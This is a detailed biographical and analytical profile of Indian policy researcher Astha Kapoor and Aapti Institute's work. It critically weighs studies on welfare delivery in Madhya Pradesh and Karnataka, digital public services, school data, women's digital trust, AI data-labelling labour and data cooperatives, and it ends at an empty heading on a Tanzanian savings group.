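# Astha Kapoor, co-founder of Aapti Institute: career, research and positions on data and AI governance

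## Education and early work on welfare payments

Astha Kapoor is an Indian public policy researcher who in 2019 co-founded Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru that studies technology and society. She works on how groups of people might govern the data that others hold about them. She also works on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and companies build their services. According to Tech Policy Press' *Astha Kapoor*, she has 15 years of experience in public policy and strategy consulting. Before she wrote about who should control such systems, she worked on welfare schemes that depended on them, where a slow server could force a family to queue for days for its food.

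Kapoor holds a master's degree in social development from the Institute of Social Studies in The Hague, according to *Aastha Kapoor*, a profile by MSC, a consultancy that employed her when it was called MicroSave. She also worked for the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a union of women in informal work, and for the consultancy Dalberg, where her clients included the Japanese and American aid agencies. At the Planning Commission, she contributed to India's twelfth five-year plan. Brookings' *Astha Kapoor* adds Future State and the philanthropic initiatives of Azim Premji, an Indian businessman, but omits MicroSave. MyData's *Astha Kapoor*, from 2020, lists all six organizations and describes her work at SEWA and Future State as research.

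These profiles don't mention a first degree or give dates for any of her posts, so the order of the posts is partly guesswork. Kapoor's name appears in a January 2012 paper connected with SEWA's work and in a May 2013 SEWA conference programme, and she published two notes for MicroSave in May 2017. The twelfth plan began in 2012, so her Planning Commission work was probably close in time to her work with SEWA.

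Much of this work concerned how a benefit reaches the person entitled to it. India's public distribution system sells subsidised grain and other staples through licensed "fair price" shops. *Alternatives to Aadhaar-based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System* (Allu, Deo and Devalkar, 2019) cites an estimate that about 42 per cent of the grain leaks into the open market. One remedy is Aadhaar, the national identity number, which the government links to each holder's fingerprints and iris scans. Requiring a customer's fingerprint to collect a ration makes it harder for a shopkeeper to record a sale that never happened. Another remedy is direct benefit transfer, in which the government pays a subsidy into the recipient's bank account. *Way Forward for Delivery of Food Subsidy in India* (Rautela and Tibrewala, 2021) describes how this works for food in Chandigarh, Puducherry, and Dadra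 and Nagar Haveli, where eligible households receive the cash value of the food subsidy every month.

### Cash grants in Madhya Pradesh

SEWA and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, tested cash grants that were more generous than a converted subsidy. Everyone in eight villages of Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, received a monthly grant to spend as they liked, while 12 similar villages received nothing, for comparison. A smaller pilot paid everyone in one tribal village and compared it with another. Over 6,000 people received grants, according to SEWA Bharat's *Conference on Unconditional Cash transfers* (2013). In the larger pilot, each adult got 200 rupees a month and each child 100, rising to 300 and 150 after a year. The tribal village received the higher amounts for all 12 months.

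Davala, Jhabvala and colleagues explain the design in *Basic Income* (2015). The grant had to raise living standards, but not by much, and it came to about 30 per cent of spending for a family at the poverty line. The team picked villages at random rather than households because paying one family and not its neighbour would have led to resentment or sharing, either of which would have made the comparison less reliable. SEWA was already active in half of the villages, and the team wanted to know whether cash does more good where an organisation also represents people.

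The sources cited here support MSC's statement that Kapoor worked on the pilot, but they do not support crediting her with its design or overall findings. Guy Standing, an economist on the project, thanked her among others for comments on *Cash Transfers*, his review of the Indian debate (Standing 2012). When SEWA and UNICEF presented the pilots' results in New Delhi in May 2013, they listed Kapoor and Shruti Gonsalves as speakers on financial inclusion and methods of implementation. Davala and colleagues do not thank her by name in the prologue to their book, though they leave most acknowledgements to a separate technical report. (Their co-author Soumya Kapoor Mehta is a different person.)

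Implementation was a large part of the work. The team planned to pay the money into accounts, but most households had none, and many villagers had no identity papers. For the first three months, the team therefore gave cash to anyone without an account, in front of an official or village head who signed an affidavit that the right person had received it. When the monsoon cut off villages, staff waded through a river with the cash boxes on their heads. SEWA's cooperative opened accounts for women in the villages where it was active, and everyone else had to go to a bank.

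In the final survey, in June and July 2012, 98 per cent of households in the villages that received the grant had a bank account, against about half in the comparison villages. Villagers had to open an account within three months to keep receiving the grant, and SEWA helped them do it, so the gap is less impressive than it looks. SEWA Bharat also reported that savings increased and that households began to save in their accounts instead of at home. Women found the cooperative's accounts easier to open and use than those of the nationalised banks.

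The household figures also don't show the individuals who missed out. In a third of households, some members had received the grant for 12 months and others had not. Davala and colleagues calculate that about 7 per cent of the villagers went unpaid because they could not open an account, and another 5 per cent because of banking problems such as a wrong account number. When the tribal pilot began, the team dropped the rule that money had to go through a bank. SEWA Bharat put take-up in the first month at 93 per cent, but according to the book, 3,670 of the 5,547 eligible people were paid that month, or 66 per cent, and most of the others got their money later. Perhaps one figure counts households and the other individuals, but neither source explains the difference.

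Davala and colleagues are fairly open about the faults in the study's design. The institute that carried out much of the baseline survey concentrated on heads of household, so 86 per cent of the main respondents were men. To make up for the poor baseline, the final survey included questions about the past, which relied on respondents' memories. SEWA coordinated the project, although the study was also testing the effect of SEWA's presence, and Renana Jhabvala, who led SEWA Bharat, co-wrote the book. Standing, another co-author, had warned readers in 2012 that he was likely to be biased because he had campaigned for unconditional cash for years. The team did take precautions. An independent economist designed the questionnaires, and the interviewers did not know the survey's purpose.

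The small number of villages also limits the findings, and a better questionnaire could not fix that. The larger pilot covered 2,034 households but only 20 villages, and households in the same village share weather, roads and shops. The tribal comparison used a single pair of villages, so a local event in either one could be mistaken for an effect of the cash.

### Food coupons in Bengaluru

The pilots in Madhya Pradesh added cash to whatever people already received, and SEWA Bharat stressed that the pilots did not test whether cash should replace subsidised grain. Whether to make that replacement became a practical question in Karnataka, and Kapoor worked on it for MicroSave.

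The state had been trying to stop leakage for some time. In 2014 it introduced weighing scales with biometric checks, then withdrew them because shopkeepers misused them and authentication was difficult. Coupons for kerosene went better. According to MicroSave, they exposed bogus and double claims and saved the state 168 million rupees (US$2.6 million). In July 2016 the food department introduced coupons for food at more than 1,000 shops across Bengaluru. (Allu and colleagues date the city's coupon system to 2015, possibly because they count the kerosene coupons.)

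A recipient first went to a Bangalore One centre, a government service counter, or to a smaller neighbourhood centre that the department had authorised. Staff entered her Aadhaar and ration card details, took her fingerprint and printed a coupon listing the grain, salt, sugar and oil she was entitled to and the small price she owed. She could take the coupon to any ration shop. The shopkeeper handed over the goods, kept the coupon, and uploaded its number to the department's database to get paid. People whose mobile number was linked to Aadhaar could request a coupon by text message instead.

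The state hired MicroSave to evaluate the system during its first two months, and Kapoor and a colleague, Vijay Ravi, wrote up the results. They found that people knew what they were due because the entitlement was printed on paper, and could argue with shopkeepers who had been shortchanging them. They also found that officials could follow demand month by month, and that households no longer depended on one dealer because a coupon was valid at any ration shop.

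People disliked the change anyway. The department had announced it without consulting recipients, who asked the evaluators, "why do they want to experiment with our daily sustenance?" For political reasons, the state government pressed the department to move everyone to coupons quickly, so there was too little testing. Aadhaar's servers responded slowly, queues formed at the centres, and some recipients spent two or three days getting a coupon. Shopkeepers made people buy extra goods before releasing their rations and stopped them from going to other shops, which removed much of the choice that the coupons offered in principle.

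Kapoor and Ravi attributed this partly to shopkeepers' low earnings. At the commission rates they list, a shop earned about 20 rupees a month from an average household's card. They estimated that a shop with over 800 cards made a profit of 3,000 rupees (US$46) a month, and concluded that corruption was inevitable at such margins. This is probably the most useful observation in the evaluation, because it means that better tracking removes shopkeepers' illegal income without replacing it.

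They still judged the coupons clearly better than the system they replaced. That judgment is hard to assess because the evaluation rests on interviews, and the published note has no sample size and no measurement of leakage before and after. The evaluation does support the narrower claim that recipients gained information and some bargaining power but had to spend more time. The department began issuing three months' coupons at once to reduce the number of trips, but the server problems continued.

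### The cash coupon and its cancellation

MicroSave then helped the state design a replacement. *Cash Coupons* (Kapoor, Ravi and Saindane, 2017) describes how it worked in the Bengaluru pilot. A woman from an entitled household went straight to a government-approved private grocer and gave her fingerprint. Government software produced a coupon for the cash value of her household's ration. She chose her food, though the software would not accept items such as fizzy drinks. She paid any excess herself and checked an itemised bill. A second fingerprint confirmed the purchase, and the department paid the grocer within a week.

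Kapoor and colleagues compared the scheme with fingerprint checks at ration shops and with bank transfers, using four criteria. Their judgements were roughly these:

| | Fingerprint checks at ration shops | Bank transfer | Cash coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Much lower, but no check on the weight handed over | No grain to divert, but the right amount is hard to set and nobody monitors spending | Grocer gets paid only after the customer confirms the sale |
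| Quality | No check on adulteration | Household picks its own food | Household picks among approved private shops |
| Convenience | Shops should stay open until most rations are gone, but many states do not enforce this | Wide choice of shops, after a trip to a bank or cash machine | Shops open most days, with no separate trip |
| Choice | Fixed grains, and cartels of shop owners obstruct switching | Complete, if the money is enough | Includes pulses, but only women can buy, and only at approved shops |

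The cash coupon comes out ahead, partly for good reasons. It removed the trip to the centre, which had taken some people days, and it let families buy protein. But one of the main objections to bank transfers applies equally to coupons, which are also a fixed sum. Kapoor and colleagues point out that grain prices vary by place and over time, so a fixed sum may not buy enough. The state set the coupon at 800 rupees for a family of five, according to The News Minute's *No more cash coupons, Karnataka BPL card holders can now get food*. Such a family's grain ration was 25 kg a month, so even if it spent the whole coupon on grain, it could match the ration only at 32 rupees a kilo or less. Researchers writing in ThePrint about later experiments with cash for food found that fixed payments repeatedly lost value when food prices rose.

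The other worry about bank transfers was that families would spend the money on something other than food. Kapoor and colleagues report that recipients themselves feared this. In Madhya Pradesh, however, SEWA Bharat found that people who received cash had more varied diets and were no more likely to increase their spending on alcohol or tobacco. The comparison is imperfect because the grants there came on top of rations. Still, the finding weakens the case for policing each purchase, which is the main difference between a cash coupon and cash.

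Policing purchases also meant keeping the Aadhaar check. The evaluation of the food coupons had attributed the queues to slow Aadhaar servers, but the cash coupon only moved the check into the grocer's shop and required two fingerprints. Allu and colleagues later argued that most of the benefit of biometrics comes from checking people once, when they register for a ration card, and that a fingerprint at every transaction is unnecessary.

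Kapoor and colleagues base all these comparisons on how the pilot was designed. They give no figures from it on prices, leakage or satisfaction, and cite food voucher programmes in other countries as support. They were also not neutral. They disclose that MicroSave assisted with the design, and MSC credits Kapoor with having "designed and implemented" the pilot. Their recommendation that other states test the idea, particularly in cities, is best read as a proposal from its designers.

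By the time they published it, Karnataka had cancelled the scheme. The food minister, U. T. Khader, had promoted it in December 2016, citing complaints about the quality of grain from northern India, and a pilot was due to start in January. On 27 January 2017 he told reporters that the government had dropped the plan for now, according to Deccan Herald (2017), although Udayavani's *Govt yet to decide on cash coupon scheme at Ration Shops* (2017) reported that he called it undecided that same day. Four days later, at a launch event for ration card applications, the chief minister, Siddaramaiah, asked the audience whether they wanted cash coupons or foodgrains. They called out "foodgrains", and he told Khader, who was on stage, not to implement the scheme at any cost, according to SahilOnline's *Chief minister orders spiking 'cash for foodgrain' scheme* (2017).

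A crowd's answer to a chief minister is less reliable than a survey, but Siddaramaiah also cited numerous complaints from citizens, and Kapoor and colleagues had themselves observed that many recipients do not regard money as a substitute for grain. If the pilot started on schedule, it lasted a month at most, too short a time to learn much about prices or diets. Its extent is uncertain, since Siddaramaiah spoke of three districts and Kapoor and colleagues of the city of Bengaluru. Their note is dated 24 May 2017 in MSC's *India focus notes*, almost four months after the government that had commissioned the scheme cancelled it, but does not mention the cancellation.

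Karnataka later put fingerprint machines in its ration shops, and 16,832 of 20,335 had them by January 2018, according to Star of Mysore. Cash returned for a while in 2023, when Siddaramaiah's government could not buy enough rice to keep an election promise and decided to pay 34 rupees for each missing kilo into recipients' bank accounts (NDTV, 2023). The state went back to rice in February 2025. The scheme most similar to the cash coupon began a year later in Puducherry, where the central government started paying food subsidies in digital currency. Recipients can spend the money only on foodgrains at authorised shops (*India Launches Digital Rupee Food Subsidy Pilot in Puducherry for PMGKAY*, 2026).

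## Aapti Institute: founding, organisation and field research

In 2019 Kapoor and Sarayu Natarajan set up Aapti to study how technology is changing people's relationships with work, with government and with themselves. That question came partly from Kapoor's earlier jobs. Data2X's *Reclaiming Power in the Digital Age* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with her, traces it to her early exposure to Aadhaar and direct benefit transfers, where she saw the potential of the new systems and the burdens they placed on the people who had to use them.

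Natarajan had worked in consulting at McKinsey, venture investing at Elevar Equity and programme management at Gray Matters Capital, according to INK Fellows' *Sarayu Natarajan*. She has a law degree from Bangalore, a master's in public policy from Columbia University and a doctorate in political science from King's College London.

A copy of the Aapti Institute team page from November 2025 lists Natarajan as "Founder" and Kapoor as "Co-Founder and Director". INK Fellows and OpenUK's *Sarayu Natarajan* both call Natarajan the founder and don't mention Kapoor. None of these pages explains the distinction. Natarajan may have begun alone and Kapoor joined a few months later, since The Org's *Sarayu Natarajan*, an entry in a business directory, dates Natarajan's post from October 2018. But a directory entry is weak evidence, and the founders may be counting from different events.

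Kapoor and Natarajan seem to divide the work loosely by subject. Kapoor leads the Data Economy Lab, which works on data sharing and governance, according to Mozilla's profile of her. OpenUK lists Natarajan's subjects as digital infrastructure, citizenship, and the inclusion and governance of technologies, and her name also appears on Aapti's labour research. But Kapoor led a long study of women's trust in digital services. Aapti's team page lists about 30 people, so much of what the institute publishes is the work of neither founder. Roughly a third of the team has a background in law.

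### Labs and funders

Aapti says it works through two labs, according to Datasphere Observatory's *Aapti Institute* (2025). The Data Economy Lab began as a collaboration with Omidyar Network India, an investor that backs both technology builders and researchers. The two organisations held an event for the lab on 28 January 2020 at the India International Centre in New Delhi. Internet Democracy Project's *Data Economy Lab* (2020) describes a plan for the lab to study data stewardship, meaning ways to open data to use while protecting the people it comes from. The organisers also wanted to influence Indian policy on non-personal data and on consent managers, services through which people permit or refuse the sharing of their data. They invited participants to help choose the lab's principles and research objectives. The Datasphere Observatory gives only a name and a link for the other lab,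 the Digital Public Lab.

Omidyar Network India, the American aid agency USAID and the German development ministry have funded particular Aapti projects. Mozilla, the foundation associated with the Firefox browser, has been a research partner. Aapti is also an in-kind partner of the Datasphere Initiative, a network concerned with data governance. The sources used here don't include Aapti's accounts, so they don't show how much of its income any one funder provides.

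A research body that depends on project funding can report its findings honestly while its funders choose the questions. Omidyar Network India helped set up the Data Economy Lab, so it had an interest in data stewardship being workable before the research began. A 2020 study of city services is a more interesting case because the same funder was paying for both the study and the technology. Project funding also ends. The US government dismantled USAID in 2025, the year after Aapti published its USAID-funded study of schools.

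### Reaching city governments online

Indian cities increasingly let residents report a broken street light or claim a service through an app or website. In 2020 Aapti worked with Omidyar Network India and the eGov Foundation, which builds such systems, to study who could use them. Its researchers spent nine months interviewing residents and ward officials in towns and cities in Andhra Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Punjab. They focused on people such systems tend to miss, including residents of informal settlements, daily wage workers, migrants and people with disabilities.

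The Bastion's *For Digital Governance Solutions to Reach the Marginalised, Working With Offline Intermediaries* reports that people knew something about their rights but less about the digital services through which they could claim them. A man in Anantapur found the municipality's number online and rang it repeatedly about an electricity problem, but the line was dead. A nearby repair shop eventually fixed his meter. A resident of an informal settlement in Chennai told the researchers he would rather not rely on the State for repairs. He expected any repairman the government sent to be a local man who might demand a bribe and have him evicted if he refused.

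Many residents instead went through someone they knew, such as an informally elected neighbourhood leader who had worked in the municipal system. Aapti recommended that governments work with these intermediaries rather than expect an app to replace them.

Interviews are good at finding this kind of thing. The city's usage figures would show that the man in Chennai had not used an app, but not that he was afraid of the person it might send. Interviews are much worse at showing how common such a fear is, especially when researchers have deliberately sought out the people most likely to be excluded. They are also weak evidence about causes. Aapti found that people in Chennai knew more about their entitlements than people in Jalandhar and were more willing to use digital services, but the two cities differ in many other ways, including how well their governments handle phone calls.

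The article's main example of success is weaker still. During the first wave of Covid-19, Mumbai's municipality worked with familiar local doctors in Dharavi, a very dense settlement. By June 2020, daily cases had fallen below 20 there while still rising in the rest of the city. This may well show that trusted local people are valuable in an epidemic, but it has little bearing on whether they would help anyone use a municipal app.

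Omidyar Network India then used the research to explain its own investment in eGov. Its *Building Digital Rails for Urban India* cites Aapti's report as showing that technology has limits and that eGov needs to engage intermediaries so that the most excluded residents benefit from its platform. Elsewhere, Omidyar Network India lists Aapti among its own investments, with the task of studying the barriers that low-income communities face in using these urban systems.

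The same investor backed both the product's builder and Aapti, which reported that the product did not reach many of its intended users. That counts against any suspicion that Aapti told its funder only good news. But Aapti's task was to find out what kept low-income residents from using the platforms, on the assumption that they should be using them. A study with a different brief might have examined whether a city would do better to spend the money on staff to answer the phone.

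### Data in Indian schools

Aapti's study with Mozilla was about school records of attendance, enrolment, test results and pupils' social background. India's education system has over 1.49 million institutions and more than 265 million students, according to Mozilla's *The Risks and Rewards of Data for India's 265 Million Students* (2024). USAID paid for the work, which more than a dozen local experts carried out over nine months and across 10 states. They formed five working groups of academics, education advocates and data scientists. Each group ran a project on a practical problem with school data, and the groups compared their results at a four-day workshop in New Delhi in November 2023. Mozilla and Aapti published the findings in June 2024.

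The groups identified eight problems, several of which stem from teachers having to fill in too many forms. Different authorities ask schools for data at different times. Teachers enter the data without extra pay, much of it by hand, and schools struggle to use the results. The education ministry and the non-profit Pratham, which run the two largest education surveys, don't coordinate with each other. Poor connections in rural areas leave gaps in the data, which can skew policy. The groups also found privacy and security risks, because many bodies with different levels of access handle the records.

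Commenting on the study, Kapoor said that students, most of them children, and their parents and teachers had no means to understand or challenge how governments and private providers used their data. She asked, "what agency do people have in this process?"

The eight recommendations do little to address Kapoor's concern. Mozilla and Aapti proposed a central agency to collect school data once a year, payment for teachers who enter it, and a data specialist in every administrative block. They also called for better training and internet connections, and for funders to consider long-term effects. These measures would probably save teachers time. A "bottom-up" feedback loop comes closest, but it is meant to assess whether the data is relevant and used. None of the eight, at least as Mozilla summarises them, would let parents see their child's record or object to its use. A central agency would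 also put more of the data in one place.

Two of the other proposals could backfire. One would give state governments a financial incentive to follow central data standards, through programmes such as the school meals scheme POSHAN. Depending on the terms, a state with poor records could then have less money for children's food, much as slow servers had held up rations in Bengaluru. The other would score schools on a leaderboard for how well they use data. If the score draws on figures that a school's own teachers enter, the school has a reason to make those figures look better than they are.

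Mozilla's summary does not include the number of schools visited or teachers interviewed, so it is hard to judge how reliable the findings are. The complaints about duplicated forms and unpaid work are specific enough to be believable without those numbers, but a claim about which problem is worst, or in which states, would need a survey.

### Women's trust in digital services

The Aapti project most clearly led by Kapoor is about why women use digital services less than men. Her 2024 speaker biography for an Asian Development Bank event says she "is leading a two year research study" of women's digital trust in India. The work was under way by 2023, when Kapoor and two Aapti colleagues, Suha Maqsood Mohamed and Ava Haidar, organised a session on it for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy.

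*Unbundling Trust to Accelerate Women's Digital Inclusion* (2023), an IGF proposal by Kapoor and her colleagues, starts from women's low use of welfare platforms and other digital public infrastructure. Some of the reasons are practical, such as not owning a phone, having trouble registering, or not being free to travel. Kapoor and her colleagues suspected that hesitation and low trust also played a part, and wanted to find out what builds or breaks trust. They planned to edit a draft framework live with participants and hoped to turn it into a tool for assessing women's trust.

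The main published finding is that women are more likely to gain confidence with technology when they learn in groups, in a supportive setting where they can experiment without shame or fear. Data2X, which reports this from Aapti's research across India, adds that self-help groups and other offline support help women avoid fraud and try new technologies, including AI.

In *Trustworthy Women*, Haidar describes how three kinds of worker provide that support in villages: community health workers, staff of government childcare and nutrition centres, and women who act as agents for banks. A health worker usually comes from the community she serves or has married into it. People regard her as educated and good with phones, so they also bring her problems outside her job. Women ask her how to use a payment app safely, or have her send money to a relative from her own account. Haidar argues that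 this gives them a place to learn without being judged.

The account is plausible, and it fits women's experience with SEWA's cooperative accounts in Madhya Pradesh. But some of what Haidar describes may not be digital trust. A woman whose health worker sends money for her may be no closer to using the app herself. Haidar also observes that the welfare system assumes people depend on these workers, which makes trusting them almost a requirement. If people have nobody else to ask, their reliance on a worker is poor evidence that they trust her. The same worker also enters data about her neighbours' pregnancies and their children's nutrition into government systems, which gives the neighbours a reason to be wary of her.

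The phrase "more likely" in the finding about groups implies a comparison, but neither Data2X nor the other descriptions of the project give a sample size or identify whom the researchers compared. Women who join a self-help group may already be more confident, or have families who let them go out. The group might also help only because someone there has time to explain. A trial could separate these explanations by offering the same lessons to some women in groups and to others individually.

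Whether a service deserves trust also matters. The man in Anantapur distrusted his municipality because nobody answered the phone, and he was right to. Haidar seems aware of this and points out that nutrition workers struggle with unstable networks, broken devices and too little money for data. Some, she says, work until midnight filling in records on their phones, for low pay and without recognition as government workers.

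### The people who label data for AI

Aapti's research on labour has moved from gig work towards the workers behind AI. Tech Policy Press's page on Avani Airan mentions her fieldwork on social security for gig workers, and in 2021 Natarajan, Mohamed and others wrote a report on data labelling. The largest recent project is a three-part series on AI labour in Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which Aapti wrote for GIZ, the German government's development agency.

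The first part, GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), explains what the workers do. Some collect and clean text, images and recordings. Others label them, for instance by drawing a boundary around each object in a street scene so that a self-driving car can learn to recognise it. Once developers have trained a model, evaluators check its output regularly because its performance can drift. Technology companies buy this labour through online platforms such as Appen or outsourcing firms such as Sama. Content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts from social media, often work for the same kinds of contractor.

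Aapti's researchers argue that poor working conditions result from this chain of contracts. Subcontracting leaves many workers outside the protection of national labour law, often on short contracts or with no written terms. Software tracks their keystrokes and errors. Moderators who repeatedly see graphic material develop anxiety, insomnia and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and non-disclosure agreements stop them from reporting it. The researchers want binding international standards as well as national ones, because a company could move the work to another country if one tightened its rules.

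They based the series on existing research and journalism, three online consultations and 38 interviews of 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were experts and practitioners, not a sample of workers. Of the 21 who agreed to be named, four came from associations of data workers, moderators or other tech workers, and none from the outsourcing firms that the report discusses. This method is a reasonable way to learn how the industry operates and what its critics want, but it can't show what share of workers lack a contract or become ill, or whether some employers are much better than others. The word "many" in the report therefore doesn't refer to a measured share.

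The funder was also closely involved in this project. GIZ staff provided "technical guidance", and one set of recommendations is addressed to international development agencies like GIZ. *Behind the Algorithms*, the page about the series on the German ministry's BMZ Digital.Global site, includes a forecast that the global data labelling market will exceed US$57 billion by 2030, so such agencies will probably commission more research like this.

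The first report's credits do not include Kapoor. Sreya Nair researched and developed it, and Aapti thanks Natarajan and three other colleagues for their contributions and guidance. Internet Policy Review's *Nighat Nighat* describes another colleague who studies working conditions in the AI supply chain. In an interview with Data2X, published the same month as the GIZ report, Kapoor suggested a different approach to the imbalance between people and technology companies, in which people could pool their data and bargain over it together.

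## Data stewardship and data cooperatives: the proposal and its trials

Apps ask each user for permission to collect data, and each user decides alone. That works poorly when data about one person also describes other people. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who uploads their DNA to a genealogy site and exposes relatives who never agreed (*How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*). Pooling data is meant to let the people affected decide together.

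In a 2022 interview with the Mozilla Foundation, Kapoor gave the example of Google Maps, which she said leaves out some communities in Bengaluru. Strangers can't find the small businesses there, and a neighbourhood that the authorities can't see may go without street lamps or pavements. Other groups have the opposite problem, because a government that wants to discriminate against a religious minority can collect a great deal of data about it. Even an accurate map can do harm, since an image showing which areas are crowded may affect rents and where construction companies invest.

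Kapoor described non-personal data such as satellite images as a grey area in Indian regulation. The images don't name anyone, so there is no individual to ask for consent. She wants communities to have a say over such data as groups, beyond each resident's right to privacy, a type of claim generally known as collective data rights. She also argues that communities need an intermediary with a duty to represent them in negotiations with governments and technology companies.

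An intermediary could do more for residents of unmapped areas, who need someone to collect data, than for groups that want less data about themselves in circulation. Kapoor pointed out that some communities have photographed and mapped their own streets, though it takes an organisation to recruit the volunteers. But a company can photograph a neighbourhood from the air without the residents' help, so an intermediary trying to limit data collection has no leverage unless the law gives it a right to object.

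### Trusts and cooperatives

The intermediary's job is data stewardship, the protective approach to data sharing that Aapti's Data Economy Lab studies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Practising data stewardship in India, early questions* (2020) adds that people should have a say in decisions about their data. The article presents early findings from the lab, which had studied over 100 existing models, so it reflects the lab's views, not necessarily Kapoor's. The lab concluded that a steward's purpose should determine its form. One that supplies transport data to start-ups would need different rules from one that bargains with the government on behalf of migrant workers.

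Kapoor has worked mostly on two forms, the data trust and the data cooperative.

| | Data trust | Data cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | People who place their data, or their legal rights over it, in the trust | People who become members, sometimes for a fee |
| Who decides | Independent trustees | The members, by vote or through a board they elect |
| What duty applies | Trustees must act in the beneficiaries' best interests | The board answers to the members under cooperative law and its own rules |
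| How it handles a data request | Trustees weigh it against the trust's purpose and negotiate terms | Members or their board approve or reject it, and each member may still be able to refuse |

Brookings' *Data co-ops*, a commentary from a working group that Kapoor co-led, describes several cooperatives as having a fiduciary responsibility, meaning a legal obligation to act in members' interests. One of them is Swash, which pools web browsing data. Kapoor had earlier co-written Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). Swash told the researchers for that paper that it used "built-in trustless structures" instead of such duties, so the commentary probably overstates the legal protection that members get.

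The 2021 study also describes how existing cooperatives handle requests for data. At MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, an ethics board first reviews a researcher's proposal. If the board admits it, the members decide by simple majority. Each member then chooses whether to release their own data, and can withdraw it later. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative of ride-hailing and delivery drivers, left these decisions to a board on which drivers held at least 51 per cent of the seats. Drivers consented once, when they signed up.

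To see what such a procedure can achieve, suppose 400 women farmers belong to a cooperative that records their sowing dates, harvests and fertiliser purchases, and a fertiliser company offers to pay for the records. A committee of members notices that the company could use them to raise prices in villages with few other suppliers. The committee proposes to sell only village averages, for one season, with a ban on resale. It leaves out two villages with three members each, because an average of three people's records could reveal much about each person. The members approve the sale by 230 votes to 170, and 50 of those who voted against it withhold their own data.

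The 50 have kept their figures private, but the company can still estimate a woman's harvest from her neighbours' harvests. In practice the vote binds the minority and, to some extent, farmers in the same villages who never joined. In a trust, the trustees would have settled all this without a meeting. That would save the farmers time, but they would depend on the trustees to spot the risk of higher prices.

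### How a steward could earn money

A steward that needs money may be tempted to sell the data it is supposed to protect. In *Principles for Revenue Models of Data Stewardship* (2020), Ramesh and Kapoor looked to institutions that manage other things on people's behalf for ways to avoid this. They accepted that new stewards might need grants, but argued that a good steward must eventually have an independent income.

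Ramesh and Kapoor considered three ways of thinking about data. If it is a common resource, a steward might resemble Scotland's trust ports, which charge harbour dues and reinvest any surplus in the port, or Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil and mineral royalties and pays residents a yearly dividend, then about $1,200. If data is a kind of labour, people could pay dues to a union whose elected committee bargains with technology companies. If it is a financial asset, a steward could work like an investment adviser. They preferred advisers whose clients pay them a fee, because advisers on commission earn more by selling more products.

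They drew five principles from these cases. A steward should be financially independent of outside interests, have some legal recognition, share the value it creates with the people who supply the data, answer to them, and plan for its long-term income. They would let a steward sell data only if the community takes an active part in decisions, because otherwise it would become "yet another data holder".

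The comparisons show well how the wrong kind of payment corrupts an intermediary, but they are less helpful on whether anyone would pay. A ship needs a harbour, and an oil company can't pump Alaska's oil without the owner's permission, but a technology company that a data steward turns away can often get similar data elsewhere. Ramesh and Kapoor observe that many people can use the same data without using it up, which is good for society but makes the data hard to charge for. They also leave running costs for later work, so their paper can't show that dues from, say, poor farmers would cover a steward's costs.

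### The search for a working data trust

By 2021 data trusts had attracted official interest. An Indian government committee had recommended appointing trustees for community data. The Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative involving governments, companies and researchers, had paid Aapti and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, to study how such trusts worked in practice. Kapoor and her Aapti colleague Soujanya Sridharan wrote the study with Jack Hardinges and Joe Massey of the Open Data Institute.

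They sent a survey to about 100 practitioners and experts and also publicised it online. Of the 45 people who replied, 22 were building or running a data trust or something similar. Thirty-seven worked in Europe or North America, so the results are weak evidence about India.

The partnership's definition of a data trust has six functions, including pooling data, negotiating its use and appointing expert trustees. Seven practitioners said their organisations performed all six, and the researchers checked their answers. One practitioner had not named an organisation, two organisations were not yet active, two made technology for data trusts, and one preferred not to define itself as a trust. The seventh was Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain data collected about them at work. The researchers found no clear evidence that it had trustees, and it agreed that it did not yet meet the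 definition.

Although 82 per cent of respondents accepted the definition, the study identified no working organisation that met it. Some of the experts complained that the data trust had become "somewhat of a fantasy". The study's finding is more credible because the researchers checked what people told them, and because advocates of data trusts can't have hoped for it.

The study has weaker evidence on benefits. Its three case studies cover MIDATA, Driver's Seat and Open Humans, a non-profit through which people donate personal data to research. The researchers chose these organisations as promising examples rather than drawing them from the survey, and relied on existing interview notes, videos and analysis. The case studies describe how each organisation makes decisions but give no figures for what members gained.

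### Women farmers in Gujarat

For her next project, in 2022, Kapoor led a working group with Bapu Vaitla of Data2X in 17 Rooms, an initiative of Brookings and the Rockefeller Foundation that sets up one group for each of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. According to the Brookings commentary, adding data to the work of existing women's cooperatives is more sensible than founding data cooperatives from scratch, because the women's cooperatives already have a way of making decisions and members who trust each other.

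The group chose Megha Mandli, a women farmers' cooperative in Gujarat that belongs to the federation of SEWA, Kapoor's former employer. Lenders have little data on women's small farms, so the women struggle to borrow. Kapoor and Vaitla (2022) proposed in *Summary of Room 9 Proceedings* that pooled records could show that the cooperative was creditworthy and help its farmers get credit. Kapoor and fellow group member Shefali Girish visited Megha to learn how it was run and what data it collected.

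In December 2022 the data cooperative was still a plan, and Kapoor and Vaitla intended to return to find out whether the farmers were willing to share their data. The Rockefeller Foundation also described its grant as support for "designing" a cooperative. The Brookings commentary, however, states that a women's farming cooperative in Gujarat, presumably Megha, "is pooling" income and credit histories. Yet Project Liberty Institute's *Unlocking Data Cooperative Opportunities in South East Asia* (2026) describes Aapti's work there only as "exploring the value proposition". None of these accounts reports that pooled data got a farmer a loan.

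The best outside evidence comes from IT for Change, a research organisation that worked with SEWA's federation on its own model for a data cooperative. IT for Change's *Creating Sustainable Data Cooperatives in the Global South* draws on interviews with frontline workers, SEWA staff and technical advisers. The researchers did their fieldwork at Megha, according to the SEWA Cooperative Federation's notice about the report.

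The researchers found that adopting digital tools slowly, without committing to one partner, helped the cooperative put its members first. But some digital processes were incomplete or redundant, and frontline workers bore most of the burden. IT for Change also wants safeguards against farmers being profiled by collectives as well as by outside companies. This usefully corrects the Brookings commentary, which treats trust within a cooperative mainly as an advantage. The research was not fully independent because SEWA was involved, and the list of interviewees does not mention ordinary farmers, whose willingness to share data Kapoor and Vaitla had wanted to test.

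### A savings group in Tanzania

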